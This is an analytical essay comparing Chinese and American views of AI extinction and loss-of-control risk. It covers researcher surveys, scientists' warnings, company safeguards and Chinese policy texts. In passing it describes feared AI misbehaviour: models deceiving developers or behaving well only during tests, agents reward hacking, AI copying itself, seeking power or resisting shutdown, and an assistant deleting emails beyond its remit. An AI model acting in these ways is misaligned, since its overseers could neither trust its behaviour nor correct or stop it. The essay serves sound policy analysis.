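Wang argues that organised resistance to AI is largely absent in China because of government control rather than public consent. In the United States, digital rights groups campaign against surveillance, labour groups press companies over job losses and environmental activists challenge data centres. Parents have sued over chatbots that they say contributed to their children's suicides. Chinese people also complain online about fraud and lost jobs. But since 2012 the government has crushed independent organisations, imprisoned human rights lawyers and silenced labour activists, leaving few groups that could turn these complaints into political pressure.

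Mao and Shi-Kupfer's older data support her. Their sample of WeChat articles included work by one Chinese environmental group but none by a non-governmental organisation that specialised in AI governance. Researchers wrote nearly half of the articles. One of the most prolific was Zeng Yi, whose surveys asked Chinese respondents about strong AI and a pause.

Other evidence shows that people in China criticise AI despite the absence of organisations. Sixth Tone's *How Does Chinese Media Write About AI?* reports that Chinese outlets have published dozens of investigations into how AI affects people's lives and work. *Scrutinizing Algorithms*, a 2024 study of Chinese journalism, found that reporters have some room for critical work on AI despite authoritarian limits. The newsletter ChinAI, which translates Chinese writing on technology, offered its readers a choice of articles that included "The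 People who Resist AI". The title shows only that a Chinese writer could write about resistance, and the people in the article may have been acting alone.

Criticism without an organisation behind it can still affect policy. In 2018 the AI company Megvii released a video of a system that monitored pupils' faces and emotions, and many people criticised it online. The education ministry later said it would regulate the use of AI in education. Wang gives a more recent example, in which a court ruled that a company could not dismiss an employee on the grounds that AI had taken his job. People widely discussed the ruling as a way of balancing innovation with workers' rights. Both cases fit her argument, since she accepts that the state responds to some public concerns, and in each case officials or judges made the decision.

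Censorship makes Chinese and American coverage harder to compare, because silence in the Chinese press could be mistaken for a lack of concern. Wang lists censored articles that urged the government to allow foreign AI tools, asked whether China was becoming an "AI island", or warned that AI would lower the quality of creative work. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, criticised facial recognition in Beijing's subway and later warned about big data surveillance and a proposed national internet identity system. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her social media account.

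Most of these examples challenge government policy or the state's power over citizens, and none is a warning that AI could escape human control. The rules for chatbots have similar priorities. The China Media Project describes sample safety questions in which advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power, and public artwork as possible extremism. So censorship probably hides more concern about surveillance than about alignment. A call for China to stop building advanced AI might be censored, though, because it would oppose a national strategy rather than ask for it to be carried out safely.

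The news platform Toutiao blocked more than 930,000 pieces of low-quality AI-generated content, according to its governance report for 2024, which ChinAI cites. Blocking posts made with AI is weak evidence of whether people may criticise the technology.

China's lack of campaign groups probably influences the news less directly. An American journalist writing about loss of control can interview the Future of Life Institute and then ask a company to respond, but a Chinese journalist has no similar independent group to call. Chinese coverage therefore depends more on whether senior scientists, companies and officials choose to talk about the subject.

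## What AI researchers and companies in each country say and do

The Chinese public is much more optimistic about AI than the American public, but Chinese AI researchers don't seem less worried than American ones. In the best survey of researchers, those who had studied in Asia considered human extinction from AI at least as likely as those who had studied in North America did. Some of China's most senior scientists have also publicly warned about it. Companies are harder to compare because employees of American companies have given numerical estimates of the danger, while recent safety news from Chinese companies covers specific measures, some of which address misuse rather than loss of control.

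### Researchers who studied in Asia

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the 2023 survey. The team contacted people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022 and offered them $50 each to take part. Of those contacted, 2,778 people, or 15%, responded.

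The researchers asked respondents for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 10% among those who took their first degree in Asia and 5% among those who took it in North America or Europe. Respondents also assigned probabilities totalling 100% to five possible long-run effects on humanity of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

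| Median probability | Studied in Asia | Studied in North America |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% | 5% |
| Machine intelligence is extremely good | 15% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% |

Respondents who had studied in Asia expected more good from AI, but they didn't consider the worst outcome any less likely. In the full sample, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%.

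The difference between 10% and 5% on extinction is less dramatic than it looks. People usually answer such questions with round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few people change their minds. This happened in the survey by Grace and colleagues, who asked different respondents different versions of the extinction question. In the most general version, 47% gave a probability of at least 10%, and the median was 5%. In a version about humans being unable to control advanced AI, that share was only four points higher, at 51%, but the median was 10%.

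The version about control is especially relevant to alignment, but its higher figure is slightly illogical, because extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction through AI by any means. Either chance produced the higher figure, or naming a specific cause made extinction easier to imagine. In both cases, the answers are too imprecise to show that researchers educated in Asia see twice as much danger as the others, but they are good evidence against the claim that they see much less.

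The "Asia" figures also cover countries other than China. Grace and colleagues group these answers by the region where respondents took their first degree, which may not be where they work now. A Tsinghua graduate at OpenAI is counted under Asia, as is an Indian professor in Bangalore. Of the respondents whose forecasts appear by region, 624 had studied in Asia and 414 in North America. Chinese graduates were probably the largest group among the 624, but their number is unpublished, so nobody can calculate a Chinese median from the published results.

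Researchers in Asia took part at 84% of the average rate. This would matter only if those who didn't take part held very different views from those who did.

Respondents who had studied in Asia also expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years sooner than everyone else. From a smaller survey in 2021, Zeng and Sun had concluded instead that Chinese scholars expected strong AI somewhat later than foreign scholars did, but their comparison was doubtful. Expecting powerful AI soon could be a reason for concern, because people would have less time to learn how to control it.

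Results on safety research are available only for all regions combined. In 2023, 70% of respondents thought society should give it higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. The survey also described the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", which is close to the definition of misalignment. 54% considered this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents didn't generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

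AI Impacts conducted its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio.hu, 2,052 people responded (10% of those invited), and 1,580 remained after the researchers removed people invited by mistake. The median answer to the general extinction question rose from 5% to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. The rise in the median again exaggerates the change in opinion, since with all versions of the question combined, the share who gave at least 10% rose only from about 47% to 51%.

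Portfolio.hu adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to survey. The survey is therefore better evidence about university researchers than about the people who build the most capable models, probably in both countries.

### Doubts about the extinction question

Some researchers object to being asked about extinction at all. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions took the danger for granted. If other sceptics did the same, the survey overstates concern.

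This problem can have skewed the results only so far. Besides the 2,778 respondents, 492 people opened the survey but answered nothing. Even if all 492 would have put the chance of extinction near zero, including them would have lowered the share giving at least 10% on the general question only from 47% to 40%. Sceptics who ignored the invitation are harder to count, but it described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so most of them wouldn't have known that the survey asked about extinction. Participants rarely skipped the subject. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the share who answered was 97% for one type of question that mentioned extinction and 95% for the other.

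*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London survey that asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. In the summer of 2024, the team emailed almost 100,000 people who had published AI papers. They analysed 4,260 completed surveys, and the response rate was 7.6%. Only 3.4% of answers were about existential risk and 4.0% about alignment and control. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%) were more common.

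O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a correction to the emphasis on extinction in public debate. It does correct the idea that most researchers think about extinction first, but it doesn't contradict the AI Impacts results, because a question about the "one thing" measures researchers' priorities rather than how likely they think each outcome is. Someone who is certain that AI will spread misinformation and thinks there is a 5% chance that it will kill everyone could name either as their main worry.

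This survey asked respondents where they worked, but the paper doesn't break down their other answers by country, so it can't be used to compare China with the United States directly. Of the 3,765 who answered, 25% worked in the United States and 8% in China, or about 940 and 300 people. Even with a breakdown, a difference of two or three percentage points between respondents in China and those in the United States could easily be chance, because only about 20 respondents in China named existential risk or alignment if they did so as often as everyone else. The survey was also available only in English, so it missed Chinese researchers who work mainly in Chinese.

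Only 9% of the researchers in the London survey thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, close to the 10% of Chinese respondents in the Melbourne study and well below the 28% of the British public in an official survey. People can be as optimistic as the Chinese public and still take the risk of extinction seriously, as AI researchers in general seem to do.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people, mostly academics who had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought such risks were generally overstated. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements, presumably because they thought the danger was real but smaller than others claim.

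Field found that respondents' beliefs tended to fall into two groups. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves. Others saw advanced AI as an agent likely to develop a drive to preserve itself, which would make it harder to switch off. Respondents with the first view knew less about alignment research, and Field suggests that teaching them the basic concepts might change their minds. But the difference in knowledge could also arise because people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers.

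All of these surveys predate the break-in at Hugging Face. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer one, published in November 2026, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, only 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said faster progress would. The questions differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that opinion has moved towards caution.

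### Senior scientists in China

Zeng Yi, whose centre conducted two of the surveys described earlier, is the most outspoken Chinese scientist on this subject. In 2023 he told the United Nations Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the short and long term. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes several of his statements. In a 2024 interview he said that superintelligence may be so far beyond people that "it will see humans as humans see ants".

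Zeng argues that a superintelligent system might harm humans without hating them if it competed with them for resources, just as builders who have nothing against ants destroy nests that are in the way. He added in his speech to the Security Council that nobody had yet given superintelligence a practical reason to protect humanity, and that finding one could take decades. In April 2026, on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders, he said that there was still no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough.

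Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner and computer scientist at Tsinghua University, warned in June 2025 that large models would start deceiving people when they were intelligent enough. He also urged people to pay attention to existential risks. Deception matters for alignment because developers judge a model largely by its behaviour. If a model behaved well only during tests, its developers could release it without knowing that its goals were wrong.

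The evidence on Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua, is weaker. MIRI states that Zeng, Yao and Xue have all expressed concern about the deadly potential of superhuman AI, but it quotes Xue only on governance. On the same panel with Sanders, he said that the existing regional and bilateral agreements on AI were fragmented and less effective than they should be, a view that someone worried only about jobs or privacy could also hold.

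MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is also not a neutral source on Chinese opinion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its founders, argues that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. The institute compiled the list to show that China is willing to coordinate with other countries, so it had no reason to include Chinese scientists who dismiss the danger. In Zeng's 2023 survey on a pause, some respondents anonymously called large models overrated and the worry meaningless.

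The list still matters because Zeng, Yao and Xue help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, and because senior scientists have more influence on policy in China than in the United States. According to Concordia AI, Xue and Zhou Bowen, who directs the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, spoke at its safety forum in Shanghai in the summer of 2026, where one of the subjects was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

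### Estimates from American companies

In the United States, some of the most outspoken people on AI risk work or have worked at AI companies. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% but gave no time period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

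These numbers are not directly comparable. Williams's estimate assumes that nobody intervenes, and he might give a much lower figure for the world he expects. Irving's could refer to the next century. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, gave no number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". His statement is more relevant to alignment than the others because it is about control, not only extinction.

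Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that month after three years there and at OpenAI, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports his claim that executives choose their words carefully for the press, but that he hears them express fear in private. If he is right, American companies' public statements understate how worried their leaders are. People also hide their real views in Chinese polls, though the pressure there comes from the state, rather than from business as in the American case.

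American researchers disagree widely about the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI. Field cites Roman Yampolskiy, who estimates a 99% chance, and Yann LeCun, who considers the probability effectively zero. Both have spent much of their careers at American universities. Anyone describing what American experts believe therefore needs to specify which experts they mean.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists Americans quote most often on the risk of human extinction from AI, work in Canada. Hinton said in September that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", though he also said that nobody knew how to estimate it. Bengio told the Canadian parliament in March that AI able to evade human control was "on the horizon". English-speaking researchers share one international debate, and Zeng, Yao and Xue also take part in it.

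The two countries' warnings differ more in form than in content. None of the Chinese scientists whom MIRI quotes gives a probability, so Zeng's level of worry can't be compared with Hubinger's. Most of the Chinese statements predate the break-in at Hugging Face, while the American ones came two months after it. The Chinese academics spoke as individuals or at official events, while several of the Americans were criticising the companies that had employed them. A Chinese engineer with Coxon's opinions would have fewer independent organisations and journalists to turn to.

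### Statements with signatures from both countries

Signatures on open letters are easier to compare because every signatory agrees to the same words. Zeng, a prominent Chinese scientist, signed both of the well-known open letters of 2023. One called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and the other said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Bengio and the heads of the main American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also signed the second.

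Counting signatures by country would be a poor measure of concern, however. American organisations wrote both texts in English and collected the first signatures from people they knew. A Chinese researcher might not have heard of a letter until it was in the news, or might have agreed with it but hesitated to join a foreign campaign. Signing also takes little commitment, and the company heads who signed the extinction statement went on building more capable models.

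Joint statements by scientists from both countries avoid some of these problems. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, joined Bengio and Russell in convening the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have produced such statements. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a report by Concordia AI, says that Chinese experts had recently discussed "red lines" that AI must not cross and a minimum level of funding for safety research. It also reports eight unofficial or semi-official dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022, only two of which focused on the safety of frontier models.

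In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. An open letter from July had a similar title, *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of development, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

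Chinese specialists noticed the argument quickly, since Concordia AI's 23 September newsletter covered "Pacing the Frontier". But both commitments came from American companies, and industry-wide coordination would have to include Chinese ones. A promise by DeepSeek or Alibaba to admit outside evaluators would be much better evidence of concern than another professor's signature, because the company would be giving up some secrecy and perhaps some speed.

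### Chinese safety papers

Research takes more effort than signing a letter. *The State of AI Safety in China* counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of frontier AI in the six months before May 2024, up from six a month in the previous seven, for a total of about 130.

Concordia AI counted only papers that had a substantial contribution from Chinese authors and studied frontier models, which mostly meant large ones. It excluded safety research on smaller models to keep the rule clear. This makes the increase harder to interpret. Researchers everywhere were moving to large language models after ChatGPT, so someone who had studied the safety of small models for years would have entered the count just by switching models. Research on making large models more capable was probably growing quickly too, so safety's share of Chinese AI research may not have grown.

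The dataset covers only papers with Chinese contributors. Without a matching American figure, the count can't show whether China does more or less safety research than the United States for its size, or whether the gap was closing.

Alignment was the most common subject in the Chinese papers, while relatively few tried to interpret what happens inside frontier models. Some of the work would be familiar to American alignment researchers. Yang Yaodong's group at Peking University studied how a weaker model might correct a stronger one, a small-scale version of humans supervising AI more capable than themselves. Tianjin University's OpenEval tested models for power-seeking, self-awareness and a tendency to cooperate with other AI systems.

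Other papers focused more on misuse or Chinese values. Of two benchmarks from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, one covered cyberattacks and biological and chemical harms, and the other tested models for values such as harmony. Getting a model to follow Chinese values is alignment in the technical sense, but researchers can work on it without worrying that people might lose control of AI.

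The report also identified 11 important research groups, most of them at universities. A group qualified if at least one member was listed among the last two or three authors, who usually guide the work, on three or more of the papers. The previous edition listed 13 groups, but used a looser rule.

Some of these groups are hard to assign to one country. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had a qualifying team, but the researchers who did the work were in the United States. Another group belonged to Microsoft Research Asia, the Chinese branch of an American company. The same problem arises in the AI Impacts surveys with people who study in one country and work in another. Concordia AI published a new edition of its report in July 2026, so the 2024 figures describe an early stage of Chinese research on frontier safety.

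### Company safeguards

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish frameworks that name dangerous capabilities and describe the safeguards a model with those capabilities would need. They also publish system cards or similar documents that report how new models performed in safety tests. The frameworks are voluntary, and a company can rewrite its own when following it becomes inconvenient. Publishing them still lets outsiders compare what a company promised with what it did.

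In 2024 Chinese companies were giving priority to problems other than alignment. According to *The State of AI Safety in China*, several influential industry associations had set up projects or committees on AI safety and security, but these dealt mainly with content and data security. However, in April of that year, employees of Chinese companies (Baidu, Tencent and Ant Group) and American ones (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) wrote or reviewed the same two standards for testing generative AI.

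One of these standards included five tests for "excessive agency", a problem close to misalignment. For example, a company might give an AI assistant permission to manage a calendar, and the same permission might also let it delete emails. The assistant could then delete messages to resolve a scheduling conflict, which nobody intended. So many competitors may have been able to agree on testing for this because it doesn't require anyone to believe in superintelligence.

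Chinese companies have since taken more specific measures. According to headlines in Concordia AI's newsletter from September and October 2026, Zhipu released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, Moonshot restricted the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks, ByteDance created a safety department, and DeepSeek worked on reducing reward hacking by its agents.

DeepSeek's work on reward hacking is the clearest case of a Chinese company dealing with misalignment, but it is weaker evidence that DeepSeek fears losing control of AI. An agent that cheats on its tests is a bad product, so any company that sells coding agents, Chinese or American, has a commercial reason to fix it. Work on reward hacking is therefore little evidence of a company's motives in either country.

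The restriction on cyberattacks addresses misuse. With a staged release, a company can look for both unexpected behaviour and ways to abuse the model while only a small group has access. ByteDance's department could be the most expensive of the four measures if the company gives it enough staff and the power to delay a product.

Caution before release matters more for Chinese companies because they make many of their best models open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can add a safeguard or shut the model down after discovering a problem, but a developer cannot do either to copies that people have already downloaded. Users can also retrain a downloaded model to stop it from refusing requests.

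American companies with closed models have more control over what they have released than companies with open models, but this difference isn't good evidence that Chinese companies care less about safety. Openness lets independent researchers examine a model thoroughly and prevents a few companies from controlling the technology. Most of the researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues wanted advanced models to be open source. People who fear concentrated power can therefore support a release that people who fear loss of control oppose.

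### Concordia's risk monitoring

Independent tests are more useful for comparing companies than the companies' own descriptions. Concordia AI runs such tests on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, published in May, it found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating.

A model could get better at refusing misuse without becoming safer against loss of control. A safeguard against misuse works if the model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent. Safety against loss of control depends on how the model behaves without a malicious user, for example on whether it deceives its developers or resists being switched off.

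The difference has plausible explanations. Developers can test refusals by asking a model thousands of dangerous questions, then train it on its mistakes. Deception is harder to measure because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Companies also have stronger incentives to prevent misuse, since a chatbot that helps a criminal causes an immediate scandal, and Chinese officials already expect companies to filter their models' output.

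Concordia AI describes the split as a general trend in frontier AI, so it does not prove that Chinese companies neglect loss of control while American ones address it. If anything, it suggests that developers have made more progress on the danger that is easier to test.

In August Concordia AI reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of the platform on 19 July, after its previous report, so some of the rise could come from changes in how the platform measures risk. Comparing the old and new indices directly would therefore be unwise.

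Concordia AI is a Chinese safety organisation, and its position could bias its work in two directions. It has a reason to emphasise progress because it presents Chinese safety efforts to foreign readers, and has briefed Google DeepMind and several Western think tanks on them. It also has a reason to emphasise problems because it exists to persuade developers to take frontier risks seriously. The 2024 count of papers fits the incentive to emphasise progress, and the finding of stagnation fits the incentive to emphasise problems, so the organisation's knowledge of China is not enough reason to accept either.

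## What the Chinese leadership says, and what its rules require

China's leaders have said since 2023 that AI must remain under human control, and in 2026 Xi Jinping spoke publicly about the danger of losing that control. The country's rules do not yet go as far as these statements. Before releasing a chatbot in China, a company has to show that the chatbot gives acceptable answers on politics and other sensitive subjects, but apparently does not have to show that people could stop it if it misbehaved. Regulators have gone further with AI agents, which they expect developers to be able to interrupt.

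### From an ethics committee to the Politburo

Senior Party leaders had long called for AI to be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Sheehan thinks they were mostly concerned with national security and sovereign control over the technology, not with the technical safety of AI systems. The demand for human control came from experts. In September 2021, a committee advising the Ministry of Science and Technology, chaired by Xue Lan, included it in a list of ethical norms. The table traces the wording from then to January 2026, using quotations and descriptions from Sheehan, MIRI, DigiChina and The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

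| Date | Text or occasion | What it contained on control or safety | Source of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Ethical Norms for New Generation AI | "ensure that AI is always under human control" | Science ministry's expert committee |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | "ensure that AI always remains under human control" | Xi Jinping |
| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision | "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" | Party leadership |
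| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | A scenario in which future AI competes with humans for control | The standards committee TC260 |
| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | "a widely recognized safety governance framework" | World AI Conference |
| September 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | "trusted application, preventing loss of control" | TC260 |
| January 2026 | Politburo study session | A warning about future technologies in general | Xi Jinping |

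The first two phrases are almost identical, but the second had much more authority because Xi introduced the 2023 initiative himself, whereas other ministries could ignore an advisory committee. According to MIRI, Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, had told the Security Council a few months before the initiative that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people needed "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments".

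Human control of AI can mean something as simple as having a bank employee approve every loan that software recommends. TC260 specified how control might be lost in the first version of its framework, which it wrote to carry out Xi's initiative, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). TC260 said that nobody could rule out future AI obtaining outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power. The Straits Times describes this as China's first explicit scenario for a future loss of control.

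A year later, TC260 went further than saying that nobody could rule the danger out. It described how the danger might begin, with a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. An expert commentary on the website of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, explained that the principle concerned threats to human survival and mentioned "AI breaking loose". This is hard to reconcile with the view that Chinese officials mean only political control when they call for controllable AI. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) adds that the new version introduced principles for grading risks, which regulators would need to impose stricter duties on more dangerous systems. But both versions are only guidance, and they may reflect what specialists persuaded the CAC to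 publish rather than what the Politburo believes.

The concern expressed in these texts did not rise steadily. The Third Plenum's clause doesn't mention human control, and its word *anquan* could mean safety or security. The 2025 Action Plan has 13 proposals. Those on safety, listed in Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), include shared testing, emergency response, exchanging information about threats and more research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). These measures would help against loss of control, but most would help just as much against cyberattacks. The plan was published in the conference's name rather than the central government's, and it doesn't name any agency to carry it out.

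Other leaders spoke about the danger before Xi did. Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier, told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries over AI could lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious threat that everyone ignores. In June 2026 Premier Li Qiang reportedly warned that humanity could end up "losing control" if governments delayed regulation. His wording is uncertain because the source, OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026), is an AI-generated summary.

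The Politburo also hears from scientists who worry about AI in particular. Zheng Nanning, an engineer who briefed it in April 2025, said in public three months later that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Concordia AI found this notable because he had not spoken publicly about frontier safety before. It is not publicly known whether he told the Politburo the same thing.

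### Xi's speech in Shanghai

On 17 July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference, China's most prominent annual AI event, which he had never attended before. The official English text of his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (Xi, 2026), is about 1,300 words. Roughly a seventh of it is about safety and control, and most of the rest is about growth, international cooperation and what China offers to developing countries.

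Xi discussed danger mainly in the second of four "observations", where he asked countries to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI. He didn't define these, but inherent risks, such as reward hacking, presumably arise within the system, and secondary risks, such as fraud or unemployment, from its effects on the world. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, to prevent malicious use and to ensure that AI is "always under human control". He listed misuse and control separately, so by control he probably meant more than keeping AI away from criminals. Near the end he returned to the subject, saying that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

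In the passage on danger, Xi also seemed to criticize the United States, though he didn't name it. He asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI" and putting one country's security above that of others. The obvious target is American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

Xi called AI a new engine of economic growth and compared it to a horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability". He did not suggest slowing its development. He also encouraged open source, without discussing how it makes emergency response harder. His most specific promises were about spreading the technology, including 5,000 training opportunities for people from developing countries over five years. He gave no date, budget or responsible agency for any of the measures against loss of control.

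### What the leadership may mean

Rebecca Arcesati, writing for DigiChina, considers Xi's use of *shikong* (loss of control) more interesting than his call for controllable AI, which had been a theme of Chinese policy for years. She knows of no earlier time he applied the word to AI specifically. But she doesn't think the speech proves he is worried about alignment. "Inherent" risks might include flaws in a model's design, which would be close to misalignment. However, an essay published the day before in the Party's main theory journal treated human control more broadly, as preserving human judgement and power. By that standard, doctors who approve whatever a diagnostic program suggests have lost some control, even if the program works as its developers intended. This is closer to passive loss of control than to a system resisting its operators.

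Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group pays more attention to where the passage came in the speech. Leaders used to mention safety at the end or in a brief list of other subjects, but Xi made it his second point. He had also discussed it at more length than usual at a science conference a few days earlier. In the DigiChina forum, Lu links the change to the quality of Chinese models. Officials could treat the danger as remote when Chinese models were far behind American ones. Now that the models are close to the frontier, China also needs to show foreign governments that it takes their concerns seriously if it wants to lead on AI governance. Lu leaves open whether the change is "strategic or opportunistic".

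A government afraid of its own models would test them at home and hold back the riskiest, even if no foreigner noticed, while one that mainly wanted influence abroad could make do with speeches and new international organisations.

MIRI is more confident and puts Xi's speech first in its list of "promising signals" that China will cooperate. It says he warned that AI "could escape human control", which slightly overstates his speech, since he spoke only of measures to prevent this. The list also leaves out his enthusiasm for growth and open source. The speech is useful evidence that Chinese leaders are willing to discuss loss of control, but it doesn't show what they would give up to prevent it.

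Alex Colville of the China Media Project is more sceptical. A year before Xi's speech, he argued that China's AI rules put political security first, though he accepts that some of the risks they list match those recognised internationally. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed an AI safety pledge that some foreign researchers took as a sign of agreement with the West. Ten of those companies also contributed to standards that treat criticism of the Party as a safety risk. When Colville asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend cultural exchange programmes for Uyghurs, a Muslim minority in western China, two named no programmes and praised the government's policies. The third recommended some but also promoted official initiatives.

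Colville's evidence that political control is a high priority doesn't show that loss of control is a low one, because a government can fear both chatbots that voice dissent and agents that escape human control. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a participant said that control and misuse had risen much higher on the Chinese agenda but that the leaders "haven't made up their mind" about them. This seems the most plausible reading of the speeches. The leaders also have a strong reason to keep developing AI while they decide. Sheehan reports that Chinese policy advisers often repeat an old Party saying, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

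### What a company has to show before release

China's binding rules on AI started with online content. Its first two AI regulations, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, required "safety/security evaluations", but Sheehan says the evaluations were meant to stop politically sensitive content and protect citizens' economic and social rights. The later rules for generative AI focused mainly on content, algorithms and data protection, according to *China's new AI rules*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

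To launch a model legally, a company must file it with the CAC and meet the regulator's standards. The China Media Project reports that the company has to filter its training data, label it using standard methods, and write a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The bank must cover every language and type of content that the service offers, and the company must update it at least monthly. The questions test for 31 risks. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*, the standard sorts these into five categories. The first, violating "core socialist values", includes undermining national unity and endangering national security. The standards took effect in November 2025.

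Passing these tests requires alignment in a narrow sense, because developers must make the model behave as the authorities want. Some of the skills also apply to other alignment problems. A team that has learned to find questions that make a model criticise the Party could use similar methods to find questions that make it deceive its users. But the tests examine a chatbot's answers, and a model could give 2,000 acceptable answers and still be able to copy itself to another computer or hide mistakes from its developers.

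ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) summarises an interview with Zhang Linghan, a law professor who studies AI governance. According to Zhang, Chinese regulation doesn't require developers to regularly red-team frontier models (deliberately try to make them misbehave), and relies mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". On this evidence, Chinese law does not require developers to test for loss of control before they release a model.

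Recent changes have not filled this gap. In 2025 the national legislature added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found no new legal requirements in it. TC260's guidelines for AI emergencies mentioned frontier risks only briefly.

In April 2026, ten institutions led by the industry ministry issued ethics rules that could matter more. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) reports that universities, research institutes and companies must now have committees that review AI projects before they start. Certain high-risk projects also need a second review by experts. A committee could stop a dangerous experiment before anyone had trained a model, which a test of the finished chatbot can't do. But a company's own committee has a reason to approve the company's projects, and state institutes were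 still planning the standards that reviewers would use to assess risk.

### CAICT's ranking

Loss of control may be missing from the tests partly because the government's technical advisers don't expect it soon. CAICT, the research institute under the industry ministry, published a report on AI safety on 24 November 2025. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT proposed ranking risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It rated data leaks from chatbots in certain industries a medium priority because they are likely but fairly mild. It considered loss of control of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match humans at most tasks) extremely severe, but rated it only a "medium-low priority" because it thought this was unlikely in the near term and the technology was immature.

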